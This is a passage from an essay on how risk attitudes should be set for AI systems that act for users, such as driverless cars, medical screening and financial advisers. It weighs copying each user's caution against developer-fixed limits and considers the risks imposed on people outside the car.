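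The argument depends on the cases being independent. Suppose that the 50% in the rescue example reflected doubt about whether a new rescue method works at all. Using it 100 times would then save either 300 people or nobody, and repetition would remove none of the risk. Cars in a fleet share their software, so a company neutral about separate accidents might still reasonably be risk averse about a fault that could affect every car at once. A risk-neutral system can also treat one kind of error as worse than the other. A screening programme can count a missed cancer as 15 times as bad as a false alarm and still minimise the expected total harm.

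Thoma thinks that either answer to the moral proxy problem involves a sacrifice. Designers who copy individual drivers' caution will build cars that almost certainly kill more people. Designers who consider only the total outcome across all cars will impose choices that reasonable users would reject, and will give companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices justified only by the total outcome, or to hold designers responsible for a total outcome that comes from following users' wishes.

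I think the case for following the individual is weak in the rescue example, because the coordinator's caution reduces the coordinator's chance of saving nobody but doesn't help the victims. Before knowing which accident they would be in, each of the four people who might be saved would have a 25% chance of rescue if the team took the certain option and a 37.5% chance if it gambled. Even a very risk-averse person choosing a policy at that point would want the team to gamble.

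The case is much stronger for a patient deciding about her own surgery. In the earlier example, if a developer's system persuaded 100,000 patients with a risk aversion of 2 to decline surgery, together they would gain the equivalent of about a billion dollars. But each would have taken a gamble she would have paid up to 31,000 dollars to avoid, and those who turned out to have cancer would get no share of the gain.

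### Copying the user or limiting the tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, compare two ways to set the risk attitude of an AI system that acts for someone. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude as closely as it can. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the tool's attitude, though users may be able to choose from a menu. Retirement savers already have such menus. In one broker's illustration covering 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44%. Savers could choose either, but the broker offered no portfolio made up entirely of shares.

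The choice between the two models depends partly on whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to protect her money, she has lost nothing, but if she minds the risk itself, the adviser has done something she objects to even though the gamble paid off. A proxy agent suits people who mind the risk itself.

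But a person's attitude to risk is difficult to copy accurately. The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and Clatterbuck and colleagues report that choices between hypothetical gambles predict behaviour poorly. People's general descriptions of how much risk they like are more reliable but less precise. A system that relied on them could sort users into a few broad groups, much like a tool that lets users choose from a menu.

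The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that a system that doesn't know its user's attitude to risk should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without them, but doesn't need permission to repair them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution also deprives people of things they want, as when an adviser invests too cautiously and leaves a client poorer in old age. Buchak's rule works well for seat belts because being late is a minor harm. It is less useful for a surgical test, where both choices could do serious damage and reasonable people disagree about which is the cautious one.

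### Risks to people outside the car

Paté-Cornell imagines a dashboard knob that lets the passenger in a driverless car set the level of risk, and warns of liability problems if the car crashes while the knob is set to a high tolerance. The passenger could blame the company for offering the setting, but the company could also blame the passenger for choosing it, and might even install the knob for that reason. The Uber case shows how easily blame can fall on the person in the car.

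An injured pedestrian has the more basic complaint that the passenger had no right to accept the risk on the pedestrian's behalf. Suppose a faster setting saves the passenger five minutes, worth 1.67 dollars at 20 dollars an hour, but adds a one-in-10-million chance of killing the passenger and a four-in-10-million chance of killing someone outside the car. If preventing a death is worth 13.2 million dollars, the added risk costs the passenger 1.32 dollars and others 5.28 dollars. A passenger who considers only her own interests will choose the faster setting for a net gain of 35 cents, although the total harm is about four times the benefit.

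A proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude to risk, could endanger other people even when the user thinks of themselves as careful. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger so averse to the risk of being late that their car drives 30 mph over the speed limit.

A tool with fixed limits protects pedestrians better, provided the limits cover the danger to people outside the car. But the developer sets those limits, and it may allow too much speed because its paying customers are the passengers. Fear of blame may also make it refuse trips that would have been safer than the alternatives. Pedestrians can't choose among the options the company offers, so a regulator has to set the limits for them, and should count the harm from refused trips as well as from crashes.

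Within such limits, a setting could still let the passenger choose between a slow, predictable route and one that is usually quicker but sometimes leaves her stranded, as long as both are equally safe for other people. A man with chest pain has far more at stake than five minutes, and a regulator might allow his car to impose somewhat more risk on others, as the law does for ambulances. Someone other than the passenger would have to confirm the emergency, though, because people who were late for work would otherwise start falsely reporting chest pain.
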